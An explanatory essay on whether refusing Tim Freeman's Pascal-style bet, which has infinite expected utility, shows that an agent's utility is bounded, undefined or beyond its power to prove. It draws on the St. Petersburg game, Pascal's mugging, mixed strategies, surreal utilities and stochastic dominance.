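# Does refusing a Pascal-style bet show that an agent's utility is bounded, undefined or beyond its power to prove?

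## The offer and the three explanations for refusing it

Freeman's offer is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Tim Freeman published it on an internet forum in 2011. The taker pays one dollar for a minute chance at a prize with no upper limit. Freeman arranged the prizes so that the bet's expected utility (roughly, the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by probability) is infinite. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility therefore seems bound to pay, but almost everyone would keep the dollar. Freeman's main explanation was that people who refuse have a bounded utility function, meaning there is a ceiling on how good any outcome can be for them. A commenter under the post sharpened this into what we can call the three-way claim, that a being that refuses has a bounded utility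 function, has no well-defined utility function, or cannot do mathematical proofs. If that is right, an observer can learn something quite deep about an agent's values from its refusal to pay one dollar.

### How the bet works

Freeman uses UTILITY for the reader's utility function, which assigns each state of the universe a number for how good the reader considers it. DUT ("difference in utility") is the utility that one extra dollar would add, and the argument requires only that it be above zero. If the reader's utility has no upper bound, then for every whole number N there is a possible state of the universe, labeled UN(N), that is worth at least DUT × 2^N to the reader. In the offer, a god is someone who can put the universe into any such state.

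The reader sends a dollar. If Freeman is a god and the offer is real, he flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then turns the universe into UN(N), where N is the number of tails. Heads on the first flip gives UN(0), worth at least DUT, and ten tails before the first heads gives UN(10), worth at least 1,024 times DUT. If he is not a god, the reader loses the dollar and nothing else happens.

The chance of exactly N tails and then a head is (1/2)^(N+1), so the outcome with N tails adds at least this much to the expected utility:

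(1/2)^(N+1) × DUT × 2^N = DUT/2

Every value of N contributes the same amount to the sum, half of what a dollar is worth, because each further tail halves the probability and doubles the prize. There are infinitely many values of N, so the sum grows past every finite number, even though every prize is finite.

All this assumes a god who keeps his word, and Freeman tells his readers that the offer is false. He thinks the argument still works because readers have observed nothing that rules out his being a god who is lying when he calls the offer false. Anyone who wasn't born certain of the contrary must therefore give that possibility some positive probability p, and an infinite sum multiplied by p is still infinite.

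Suppose p is 10^-30 and each prize is worth exactly DUT × 2^N. The first K outcomes then contribute p × K × DUT/2 to the expected utility. K has to reach 2 × 10^30 to make up for losing a dollar, which is worth about DUT. With fewer outcomes than that, the bet is a bad one, even if some of the prizes are 2^(10^30) times as good as a dollar. The infinite expected utility, and with it the case for paying, depends on even larger and less probable prizes.

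If the first dollar brings nothing, the same reasoning applies to the next, and by induction the reader should send everything. Freeman let readers pay by PayPal and promised not to spend the money on anything they would find especially valuable, so that nobody would pay to support a good cause. By 7 June 2011 he had received nothing. This is weak evidence for bounded utility in particular, since every explanation of refusal predicts that nobody would pay.

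### The terms of the claim

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. For example, an agent might assign 0 to an empty plate, 1 to an apple and 3 to a mango. A coin flip between a mango and an empty plate then has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent prefers the flip to a sure apple.

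The agent's utilities therefore commit it to trades, and Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, uses such trades to explain what utilities mean. Someone who values one gain a million times as much as another must be willing to trade a guarantee of the smaller gain for a 1 in 999,999 chance of the larger. (The entry's own example reverses the two gains by mistake.) According to Arbital, anyone who refuses the trade either is not a consistent expected-utility agent or does not really value the larger gain that highly. Freeman reasons about his dollar in much the same way.

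Utility is bounded if some finite number limits how good and how bad any outcome can be, and unbounded otherwise. An agent that gives n happy days of life a utility of n has unbounded utility. If it gives them n/(n + 1,000) instead, then 1,000 days are worth 1/2, 2,000 days are worth 2/3, and a billion days are worth slightly less than 1. This agent always prefers more days to fewer, but no number of days is worth 1. For such an agent, the states UN(N) don't exist beyond some N, so Freeman cannot construct his bet.

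A sum of infinitely many terms can be infinite or undefined, and later arguments depend on the difference. Freeman's offer has infinite expected utility, because the sum grows past every finite number in one direction only. Suppose instead that an even number of tails wins 2^N units of utility and an odd number loses 2^N. The terms are then +1/2, −1/2, +1/2, −1/2 and so on, and their total depends on the order in which they are added. It stays at zero if each gain is paired with the loss after it, but grows without limit if two gains are taken for every loss. Because the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, the expected utility of this bet is undefined, meaning that it has no value, finite or infinite.

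In the theory of computation, a system is Turing-complete if it can run any computer program, given unlimited time and memory. An ordinary laptop would be Turing-complete if it had unlimited memory, but a pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies would not. This matters for proof because each step of a formal proof follows fixed rules, so a program can check the steps. A program can also go through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds the one it needs.

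*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a utility function as computable if some Turing machine (an idealized computer), given any description of the world and any margin of error, prints a number within that margin of the true utility and halts. One reason for wanting this property is that the agent has to be able to use its utility function. Counting happy days is computable, provided that the description of the world allows the count. But a utility function can be well defined without being computable. Suppose an agent gives utility 1 to every computer program that eventually stops and 0 to every program that runs forever. Every program then has a definite utility, but no single program can work out that utility in every case.

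### From the St. Petersburg game to Pascal's mugging

Freeman took his coin from the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of September 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a version in which a player flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. Each possible n has probability (1/2)^n and so adds one dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis of the game in Saint Petersburg in 1738. He thought any reasonable man would still gladly sell his place in it for twenty ducats.

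Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that each extra dollar is worth less to a person the more money he has. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the game's expected utility is finite, and a player with a million dollars should pay no more than $20.88 to enter. Karl Menger later pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize after n flips is e^(2^n) dollars, its natural logarithm is 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite. Prizes can be raised in this way to produce the same result for any unbounded utility function. Freeman doesn't need to raise them because he states his prizes in utility from the start, so the declining value of money doesn't affect them.

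Others objected, correctly, that no casino could honour the bet. If the banker has slightly over a billion dollars, the expected winnings are only about $30. Freeman uses a god in the example to remove this limit. When a reader protested that a human life is too short for endless coin flips, Freeman answered that a god could stop time while flipping.

The willingness to act on a tiny probability goes back to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should live as a believer because any positive chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post on bounded utility, gives the familiar objection that one can imagine a god who rewards any action with infinite utility, so the argument recommends every action. The post treats this as an argument against infinite utilities but "not quite" against unbounded ones. This distinction matters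 for Freeman because all of his prizes are finite.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already moved the wager to finite prizes. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he recalls coining the name "Pascal's Mugging" in late 2007 for a problem that arises from combining conventional decision theory with conventional views about evidence. On those views, a hypothesis starts out less probable the more information it takes to state, so one that needs 20 bits gets a penalty factor of 2^-20, about one in a million. In one of his examples, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside the simulated world to create and kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits.

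The threat works because a short expression can name a huge number. The expression 10^10^10 has eight characters, or 64 bits in ordinary text encoding. A penalty of 2^-64 is severe, roughly one in 18 billion billion, but the number has ten billion digits after the leading 1. By this reckoning, the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's Mugging*, retold the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger first promises to return double the money the next day. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises his offer. Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 days of happy life are twice as good as 1,000. Therefore, however small a positive probability he puts on being repaid, some finite prize makes the deal worth taking. Pascal finally gives up the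 wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

Bostrom's mugger has to name a prize, and Pascal can answer each time that a larger promise is less likely to be kept. Freeman's version weakens that answer because the reader assigns a single probability, to the hypothesis that Freeman is a god and the offer is real. Given that hypothesis, the coin fixes the chances of all the prizes. Commenters disputed whether a reader has to give the hypothesis any positive probability.

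### The exchange under the post

One commenter replied that his brain can represent only finitely many numbers, so as the promised utilities get larger, his probability of receiving them rounds to zero. The sum is then less than a dollar for him, and he can refuse without a ceiling on utility. He later added that he had not meant to argue against bounded utility and that his own preferences were probably bounded.

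Another commenter answered, "You don't have to do the sum explicitly." A Turing-complete being, which a human "probably" is, can prove things about a sum without working through its terms. For any number M, let p be the probability that the offer is real. Each outcome adds at least p × DUT/2, so more than 2M/(p × DUT) outcomes together add more than M. Since M can be any number, the sum has no finite total. A person can follow this proof without representing any of the enormous utilities or storing a probability too small for the brain to hold.

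The commenter concluded from this that someone who has not sent the money must "not be capable of mathematical proofs", have a bounded utility function, or have "no well-defined utility function at all". He found the human case fairly uninteresting because he thought that all humans probably lack a well-defined utility function. So he asked whether an AI should send Freeman its money if its designer knows that it can do proofs and has given it a well-defined utility function.

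The claim implies that any agent with a well-defined, unbounded utility function and the ability to do proofs will pay. A single coherent agent that meets these conditions and still refuses would refute it.

Freeman's own list had left more room for such an agent. He wrote that a reader who understands the post and keeps the money has a bounded utility function, or perhaps does not choose actions to maximize expected utility even on reflection, or perhaps has found a flaw in the argument. Bounded utility is on both lists, and the inability to do proofs roughly corresponds to failing Freeman's condition that the reader understands the post. Freeman's other two explanations match the other list less closely.

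The commenter replaced Freeman's "does not maximize expected utility" with "has no well-defined utility function", which is narrower on a natural reading. The naturalist Buffon held in 1777 that a reasonable person ignores any event less likely than one in 10,000. An agent could put an exact number on every outcome, follow Buffon's rule, and refuse Freeman's offer. This agent has no utility function under the strict definition, because it does not choose by maximizing the expected value of those numbers. But its values are still precise. It departs from the theory in how it handles probability, which Freeman's wording explicitly covers.

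The three-way claim omits the possibility that the argument is flawed. Another participant noticed this at once and said that he could have a defined, unbounded utility function, do proofs, and still keep his money, because the premise was wrong. When someone asked him to define that function, he did not. His difficulty is some evidence that humans lack well-defined utility functions, but it has no bearing on whether the premise is wrong, and a designed AI could have its utility function written down in full.

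## Whether infinite expected utility proves that the agent should pay

The argument for paying could be flawed at any of its steps, so it helps to number them.

1. For every finite number, some possible outcome is worth at least that much to the agent.
2. The agent gives a positive probability p to the hypothesis that Freeman is a god and the offer is real.
3. If the hypothesis is true, the coin gives N tails and then a head with probability (1/2)^(N+1), and Freeman delivers UN(N).
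4. Paying therefore has infinite expected utility.
5. Keeping the dollar has less expected utility than paying.
6. The agent does whatever has the most expected utility.

If premises 5 and 6 are true, the agent pays. Freeman argues for the first four steps and then concludes that the reader should send the dollar. He never works out the expected utility of keeping the dollar, so he assumes premise 5 without stating it. The three-way claim relies on the same assumption.

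Only the step from the first three premises to the fourth is mathematical. A being that can do proofs can prove that step, as the commenter explained. (It must also assume that paying doesn't risk an infinite expected loss from some other source, which would make the total undefined.) But no proof can establish the premises themselves. Premise 1 concerns the agent's values, and an agent with bounded utility rejects it. Premises 2 and 3 concern the agent's beliefs, and some people refuse because they give the offer no probability at all, or because they think larger prizes are less likely. Premise 6 concerns how the agent chooses.

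Infinity is greater than any finite number, so premise 5 holds if keeping the dollar has a finite expected utility. Whether that utility is finite depends on everything that might happen to an agent that keeps its dollar.

### How keeping the dollar can also have infinite expected utility

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, found a gap of this kind in Pascal's argument, building on points that Jeffrey and Duff had made in the 1980s. Pascal assumes that only living as a believer has infinite expected utility. Hájek grants every premise and then considers a person who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

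1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (a finite number) = ∞

By this measure, the coin-tosser does exactly as well as the committed believer. So does someone who will wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins next week. Decision theorists call these plans mixed strategies, because the agent lets chance decide which action to take.

Even without the coin, someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of becoming a believer later, and any positive chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected utility, and Pascal has given no reason to choose one over another. His argument was supposed to work for any positive probability, however small, so it also supports every action with a positive probability of ending in belief.

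A commenter raised this objection under Freeman's post, saying that taking the bet and not taking it both have infinite expected utility, "even if there are no other infinite expected utility lotteries". An agent that keeps its dollar today might still send it next week.

Freeman's prizes are all finite, unlike Pascal's heaven, but the objection still works. Suppose an agent that keeps its dollar has a chance r of sending it later, while the offer is still open. Each possible number of tails then adds r × p × DUT/2 to the expected utility of keeping the dollar for now. If r is one in a million, these contributions are a million times smaller than the ones for paying at once, but there are infinitely many of them, all the same size, so they also add up to infinity.

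*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends Pascal against the objection. One possible defense is that a person whose coin lands tails has to decide again a moment later. If they toss the coin each time, it will almost certainly land heads eventually, and they will wager. Similarly, an agent that keeps tossing a coin to decide whether to send Freeman its dollar would eventually send it. But this assumes the agent keeps tossing. If every action has the same infinite expected utility, resolving never to think about the offer again is just as good as tossing again, provided there is some chance the resolution fails.

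The objection also works if the agent will never pay Freeman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that it requires only that infinite reward could come from some other source. The source could be inanimate, such as a machine that gives people infinite pleasure whatever they believe. For an agent with unbounded utility, it could be another stranger with a similar offer, or a god who plays the coin game with people who turn Freeman down. Freeman agreed that such an agent faces many bets with infinite expected utility, and that he is unlikely to get the money if it takes them into account.

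It would be hard for an agent who accepts premise 2 to justify giving all these alternatives a probability of zero. Freeman argues that his offer deserves a positive probability because nothing the reader has observed rules it out. In its strictest form, this idea is the principle of regularity, which allows a probability of zero only for contradictions. Hájek notes that Pascal should welcome regularity, because it supports the premise that God's existence has a positive probability. But regularity also requires a positive probability that a person will end up wagering for God, whatever they do now. Freeman has the same problem. If his offer deserves a positive probability because nobody can rule it out, then so does a god who rewards people for keeping their dollars. His reason for premise 2 is therefore also a reason to doubt premise 5.

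Greater skill at proofs doesn't help Freeman, because an agent that can prove that paying has infinite expected utility can prove the same about keeping the dollar, with only small changes to the proof. Both actions then have infinite expected utility, and premise 6 favors neither.

If every action has the same infinite expected utility, the agent makes no error whether it refuses the bet and keeps its dollar or burns the dollar. Hájek concludes that all practical reasoning would then be useless. Since it clearly isn't, he takes the result to refute either decision theory or the use of infinite utilities in this simple form.

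### Freeman's apple

Freeman replied that he didn't much care whether anyone accepted his offer. He wanted to show that people with unbounded utility lose, and thought they would lose even if they kept their money. He gave the example of a hungry person with an apple, who should decide whether to eat it by thinking about the apple, not about whether Freeman might be a god who disapproves of eating apples or the commenter a god who encourages it. With unbounded utility, remote possibilities like these outweigh the ordinary value of the apple.

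The commenter answered that an agent that gives in to Pascal's mugging will still eat lunch, because going hungry would make it less likely to achieve any goal, finite or infinite. Another participant said that staying alive makes it easier to please unlikely gods. Freeman objected that he had chosen the apple because it was trivial, and that treating it as a matter of survival missed the point. He said that "something is broken" if a person has to think about unlikely gods before eating an apple.

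He also argued that nobody could carry out the calculation, because there are too many unlikely gods. In practice, people would be guided by whichever gods someone had mentioned in the last minute. A participant replied that an agent could estimate or prove that eating the apple was better overall without considering each god separately. The other commenter had said the same about Freeman's sum. But here the agent would need a proof about all its remote possibilities together, and nobody in the exchange offered one.

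The commenter then asked for a case in which bounded and unbounded utility recommend different actions. Freeman said his original offer was such a case if one could exclude all but one of the competing gods, but that otherwise he didn't have an example. He said he should "retreat and reconsider", and that he wanted to read Hájek's paper.

Freeman had argued that an agent with unbounded utility would pay. His worry about the apple is reasonable, but it suggests a different conclusion, that unbounded utility makes an agent decide everyday questions for strange reasons. Someone might give up unbounded utility because of this, and the commenter himself thought that bounded utility usually describes human behavior better. But an agent with unbounded utility can eat its apple for the sake of remote gods and still refuse to pay the dollar.

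### Giving infinite expectations different sizes

If all infinite expectations are equal, the agent cannot use them to choose between its options. One solution is a tie-breaking rule. Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that a person facing several actions with infinite expected utility should choose the one most likely to win the prize. This rules out the coin-tosser, who is only half as likely to wager for God. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal's argument doesn't contain it.

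A participant in the discussion under Freeman's post thought the rule of maximizing the chance of an infinite payout was too obvious to need a name, let alone a paper. The commenter replied that an agent that follows only this rule, and values all infinite payouts equally, behaves approximately as if it had bounded utility. It acts as if an infinite payout were worth 1 and everything else 0, so no action can have an expected utility above 1. The behavior of such an agent would support Freeman's view that workable utilities are bounded.

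Another solution is to use numbers that distinguish between infinite quantities. The hyperreal numbers add infinite quantities to the ordinary numbers while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic, so infinity minus 3 is smaller than infinity. The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers have the same advantage. He defined each new number by the numbers just below and above it. The number with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on below it and nothing above it is ω (omega), the first infinite number. Half of ω is less than ω, which is less than ω + 1.

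*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses surreal numbers for utilities. In one example, three coin flips all pay an infinite prize on heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second adds 10,000 units of utility and the third takes away 10,000. A sensible person would rank the second flip highest and the third lowest. With ordinary infinity, all three have the same expected utility. If the prize is instead worth the surreal number ω, their expected utilities are 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, which gives the sensible ranking. The paper also proves that an agent's preferences can be represented this way if they satisfy slightly altered versions of the standard conditions for expected utility.

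We can apply this method to the dollar. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of winning a prize worth ω if it pays, and a chance q of winning it if it keeps the dollar. If the dollar itself is worth 1, the expected utilities are:

- paying: pω
- keeping: qω + 1
- keeping minus paying: (q − p)ω + 1

If p is 10^-30 and q is 2 × 10^-30, the difference is 10^-30 × ω + 1, which is infinite, so the agent should keep its dollar. If p and q are equal, the infinite parts cancel and leave a difference of 1, so it should still keep the dollar. If p is larger than q by any ordinary positive amount, it should pay.

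Freeman thought hyperreal utilities would change nothing, because paying would still beat spending the dollar on something ordinary. This is correct if q is zero, but the commenter thought q was larger than p. He argued that if infinite utility is possible at all, people are much more likely to reach it by gathering information and developing technology than by paying Freeman. An agent could at least save its dollar for a more plausible mugger. If Freeman wrote his name on the Moon in craters or turned the Sun into cheese, paying might become the better choice for an agent with unbounded utility.

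Another reader noted that Freeman had denied being a god. This reader thought some stranger would willingly claim to be one and would surely offer better odds.

Five dollars given to a malaria charity might help save a child who later discovers a way into other dimensions and rescues more people than any mugger has mentioned. Both this story and the mugger's depend on a long series of unlikely events, and it isn't obvious that the mugger's is more likely.

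These arguments give some support to the view that q is at least as large as p, but nobody knows how to estimate either probability. An agent with different beliefs could reasonably conclude that p is larger. Premise 5 can therefore be true for one agent and false for another, even if they have the same utility function and are equally good at proofs.

Chen and Rubio reach a similar conclusion about Pascal's wager. In their example, Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. Each reward is worth ω, each punishment −ω, and an ordinary life without gods 100. If a person gives Zeus a probability of 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1 and no god 0.1, following Zeus has an expected utility of 0.7ω + 10 and atheism −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, following Zeus has an expected utility of 0.1ω + 50 and atheism 0.3ω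 + 50. The infinite rewards no longer settle which choice is better, because that depends on how likely each god is.

A version of the mugging also arises with surreal utilities. Some infinite surreal numbers are infinitely larger than others, so an ordinary positive chance of the larger prize outweighs any chance of the smaller one. In another version of Chen and Rubio's example, Apollo's reward belongs to a much higher order of infinity than Zeus's, so atheism is the better choice even for a person who gives Zeus a probability of 0.5 and Apollo only 0.1. A mugger who could promise infinite prizes would therefore want to promise a higher order of infinity than his rivals.

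Hájek objects to surreal utilities because Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing, whereas if salvation is worth ω, an outcome worth ω + 1 is better. Chen and Rubio doubt that salvation without an apple is as good as salvation with one. Freeman can avoid this dispute because an agent with unbounded utility has no best possible outcome. But surreal utilities don't remove his worry about the hungry person. If eating the apple changes the chance of an infinite prize by any ordinary amount, however small, its taste still makes no difference to the decision.

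A more serious difficulty is that Freeman offers a game with infinitely many finite prizes, not a single prize worth ω, so the agent needs a way to value the whole game. A commenter on his post noticed the problem. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value X, putting another 1 at the front gives the same series, so X + 1 = X, which is false for every surreal number. Chen and Rubio limit their theory to cases with finitely many possibilities and leave infinite sums for later work. The calculation with p and q therefore shows how an agent could rank infinite prizes, but it doesn't strictly cover the coin game.

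### Comparing the chances without adding them up

Stochastic dominance offers a way to compare the two actions without adding up the series. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) illustrates this with two free tickets for a fair coin flip, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. Each has a 1/2 probability of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates.

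Hardly any decision theorists defend choosing a dominated option. Whatever result a person hopes for, another option is at least as likely to produce one at least as good.

The table below applies this test to Freeman's offer. It assumes that N tails bring a net gain worth exactly 2^N dollars, and that the agent has a chance p of playing the game if it pays a dollar and a chance q of playing the same game for free if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't get to play loses only the dollar, if it paid one.

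| Result at least as good as | Probability if it pays | Probability if it keeps the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| losing a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| no change | p | 1 |
| gaining $1 | p | q |
| gaining $2 | p/2 | q/2 |
| gaining $1,024 | p/1,024 | q/1,024 |

If q is at least as large as p, keeping the dollar does at least as well in every row and better in the second, so it dominates. The same is true for every larger gain. This settles the comparison for the coin game, with all its finite prizes, without having to work out what the whole game is worth. An agent that can do proofs can also prove this.

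If q is zero, neither option dominates the other. Keeping the dollar is much more likely to leave the agent no worse off, but the agent has a chance of a large gain only if it pays. Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible whenever no other option dominates it, so a rational person may choose either one.

Tarsney applies his rule to the St. Petersburg game. Expected utility theory requires a person to choose the game over a certain payoff of 100. Under Tarsney's rule, either choice is acceptable, because the game has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying 100 or more but can pay far more. The rule can also distinguish options that expected utility theory treats as equal. If the same game is also available with every prize increased by 1, it is irrational under the rule to choose the original.

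An agent that follows Tarsney's rule can therefore refuse Freeman even if keeping the dollar has only a finite expected utility. But this agent rejects premise 6 instead of premise 5, so a defender of the three-way claim could say that, like the agent that follows Buffon's rule, it has no well-defined utility function.

*Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) describes replacing expected utility altogether as "absurd" and recommends dominance only as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. An agent that follows this advice uses dominance when its options have infinite or undefined expected utilities, and otherwise maximizes expected utility. In the infinite case, premise 6 alone gives it no way to choose.

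### How uncertainty about everything else can change the answer

Tarsney's rule seems at first to allow a person to save 10 lives with probability 0.51 when they could save 1,000 with probability 0.5, which would make it too permissive. He answers that people are also uncertain about things their choice doesn't affect, and that this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

Suppose a gamble will save two lives with probability 1/2 and cause one death with probability 1/2. On its own, it neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. But suppose the person choosing cares about the total value in the universe and doesn't know how much value is elsewhere. For any target total, the gamble helps reach it if the value elsewhere is up to two lives short and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if the value elsewhere meets the target with less than one life's worth to spare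 and the gamble fails.

The range of background totals for which the gamble can help is twice as wide as the range for which it can hurt. If the person thinks that nearby totals are about equally likely, taking the gamble raises the chance of reaching every target, so it dominates doing nothing. This requires that the probability of extreme background totals not fall too quickly, and that the uncertainty about the background total be wide compared with the stakes.

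Under these conditions, dominance requires nearly the same choices as expected utility for ordinary gambles but allows more freedom for gambles on improbable outcomes. Tarsney calculates an example in which the person is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of zero. A gamble has a probability of 1/2 of causing one death and a smaller probability of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the probability of saving the two lives is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if that probability is above about 0.25226. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.00025 and about 0.0030, so dominance requires a chance of success more than ten times as large as a higher expected value does.

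Below a certain probability, even an unlimited prize doesn't make a gamble dominate the safe option. When the safe option is saving one life for certain, Tarsney finds that this threshold is roughly one divided by the width of the background uncertainty, measured in lives. He thinks that this width should be at least a billion for someone who cares about the whole universe, and probably much more. With a width of a billion, a person may refuse any such gamble whose chance of success is well below one in a billion.

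Freeman's game is harder to make dominant than a single enormous prize, because most of its probability goes to small prizes. For a rough estimate, suppose the background uncertainty is spread fairly evenly over a range worth W dollars. Prizes smaller than W then count in proportion to their size, but increasing a prize far beyond W adds almost nothing, because a prize that large already outweighs nearly any background total. About log2(W) of Freeman's prizes are smaller than W, and each contributes p × half a dollar. Together they make up for the dollar only if p × log2(W)/2 is about 1, so W must be around 2^(2/p). If p is 10^-30, this is 2^(2 × 10^30) dollars.

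That is far wider than the billion lives that Tarsney suggests as a minimum, but not wider than every cosmological estimate. Tarsney mentions one model that suggests a universe of at least 10^10^10^122 Hubble volumes, each a region of astronomical size. An agent that cared about all of this universe, and was uncertain about the universe's total value on that scale, might have to pay Freeman if keeping the dollar gave it no chance of a similar game. But background uncertainty never removes an existing dominance relation, so if q is at least as large as p, the agent should still keep its dollar.

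### An agent that refuses without error

We can now describe an agent that refuses and doesn't fit any of the three explanations. It assigns n happy days a utility of n, so its utility is unbounded and well defined. It values a dollar as much as one happy day. It assigns a probability of 10^-30 to Freeman's offer being real and 2 × 10^-30 to there being a god who plays the same game for free with everyone who refuses Freeman's offer. It maximizes expected utility, and uses stochastic dominance to compare actions that both have infinite expected utility.

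This agent can prove that paying and keeping its dollar both have infinite expected utility. It can also prove that keeping the dollar is at least as likely as paying to reach any given level of utility, and more likely to reach some levels. It refuses because of what it has proved, so its refusal doesn't depend on an upper limit on its utility or a failure to follow the argument.

The agent has no evidence against a god who rewards refusal that it doesn't also have against Freeman's offer, which Freeman himself says is false. Anyone who dismisses this god as an arbitrary invention would need a reason to think that Freeman's god is more likely than all the alternatives that favor keeping the dollar.

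The commenter could also rescue the claim by adding the condition that keeping the dollar has only finite expected utility. Premise 5 would then be true, and an agent that accepted the other premises would have to pay. This is close to Freeman's concession that his example works if one can exclude all but one of the competing gods. But the condition concerns the agent's beliefs, and an observer can't check it by watching the agent refuse. The agent may have bounded utility, or it may think that its dollar has at least as good a chance of an enormous reward elsewhere.

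## Refusing for lack of a proof

If keeping the dollar gives an agent no chance of a similar prize, and so is worth only one dollar, then an agent with unbounded utility that accepts Freeman's other premises should pay. According to the three-way claim, if its utility function is well defined and it still refuses, it must be unable to do mathematical proofs.

Several limits can keep an agent from proving that a bet is worth taking. Its arithmetic may not be precise enough for the numbers in the bet, or it may run out of time before it finishes. It may also need a fact that is true but cannot be proved from its axioms, or basic assumptions.

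### What it takes to be capable of proofs

The commenter thought humans could do proofs because they are "probably" Turing-complete. But being Turing-complete only ensures that a system can run a program that searches for proofs, not that it does. A computer used only for payroll could run one too, but it will never prove anything. Another computer might evaluate bets by adding up terms until a deadline and comparing the total with the price. It would refuse Freeman's offer, even though it could have run a theorem prover instead.

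No brain or real computer is strictly Turing-complete, since its memory is limited. This limit matters little in Freeman's case because the proof is short enough to fit easily in a human brain.

But even a short proof can be hard to find. An alphabet of 30 symbols has about 5 × 10^147 strings of 100 symbols, far too many for a program to try, so a practical prover has to guess well about where to look. The three-way claim therefore works only if "capable of mathematical proofs" means that the agent looks for the relevant proof, finds it in the time available, and acts on it.

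### Rounding small probabilities to zero

Freeman told the reader whose brain rounds small probabilities to zero that such a brain would do better to limit its utilities too. If an agent rounds every probability below some small number ε (epsilon) to zero, it knows only that each rounded probability was between 0 and ε. If it must choose between eating an apple and a remote chance of a payoff L, that chance is worth between 0 and L × ε. When L × ε is more than the apple is worth, the agent doesn't know which to choose, or how much it might lose by choosing wrongly.

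For example, let ε be 10^-20 and the apple be worth 1. The agent can safely ignore a payoff of 10^15, since a chance at it is worth at most 0.00001. But a chance at a payoff of 10^30 could be worth anywhere from nothing to ten billion apples. To avoid this uncertainty, the agent has to keep every payoff below its ordinary stakes divided by ε, which is 10^20 here. That limit is a bound on utility, so Freeman's reply makes the rounding defense a case of his own explanation.

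The reply gives a coarse reasoner a good practical reason to use bounded numbers, but it doesn't show that the things the reasoner values are bounded. An agent could value n happy days at n, know that its estimates are poor, and try to improve them when a large payoff comes up.

Poor precision does not always favor refusal either. In another forum discussion of Pascal's mugging, a commenter considered someone who can estimate probabilities only to within 1%. This person might have to treat every far-fetched story as 1% likely, and would then pay many muggers. The commenter preferred to discard such stories, but that is a decision to ignore small probabilities, which an agent can make no matter how good it is at proofs.

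Most computers, for example, round numbers to fit a 64-bit format called double precision. The largest power of two it can hold is 2^1023, and anything from 2^1024 upward becomes a special value for infinity. The smallest positive number it can hold is 2^-1074, and half of that rounds to zero. Suppose that a dollar is worth 1, that the prize for N tails is worth 2^N and, for now, that the offer is real.

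| Number of tails | Stored probability | Stored prize | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | correct | correct | 1/2 |
| 1,024 to 1,073 | correct | infinity | infinity |
| 1,074 or more | 0 | infinity | "not a number" |

In this format, zero times infinity gives "not a number", as does any sum that contains "not a number". If the machine stops after 1,000 terms, it gets a total of 500, multiplies that by the tiny probability that the offer is real, and refuses. After 1,050 terms the total is infinity, and the machine pays. After 1,100 terms the total is "not a number", and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than something else comes out false. A program told to "pay if paying is worth more, otherwise keep the dollar" will then refuse, while one told to "keep the dollar if keeping is worth at least as much, otherwise pay" will pay.

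A programmer might tell the machine to skip every outcome whose probability has rounded to zero. This works if the machine first multiplies each outcome's probability by the probability that the offer is real, using 10^-30 for the latter. The combined probability then rounds to zero at 975 tails, before the prize becomes infinite. But if the machine assigns the offer a probability above about 10^-15, the prize becomes infinite first. The same happens at 10^-30 if the god offers 4^N instead of 2^N.

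Capping utilities is more reliable. If no outcome is worth more than B, the bet is worth at most p × B, where p is again the probability that the offer is real. With p at 10^-30 and a cap of 10^29 dollars, the bet is worth at most ten cents whatever the god promises. The format's upper limit, about 10^308, is too high to serve as this cap, because under the 4^N offer the single outcome of 511 tails would still contribute more than 10^123 dollars.

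All of these failures come from the way the machine stores numbers. If it stored base-2 logarithms instead, it would add −(N + 1) and N, get −1 every time, and correctly conclude that each product is 1/2. The commenter's proof doesn't need the numbers at all. So an agent that refuses only because of rounding has failed to prove something it could have proved with better methods, much as the three-way claim supposes.

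### Whether a finite mind has bounded utility

The reader who rounded his probabilities later gave another reason for thinking that his preferences are bounded. He can tell apart only finitely many worlds or mental states. If each has a finite utility, the highest is an upper bound.

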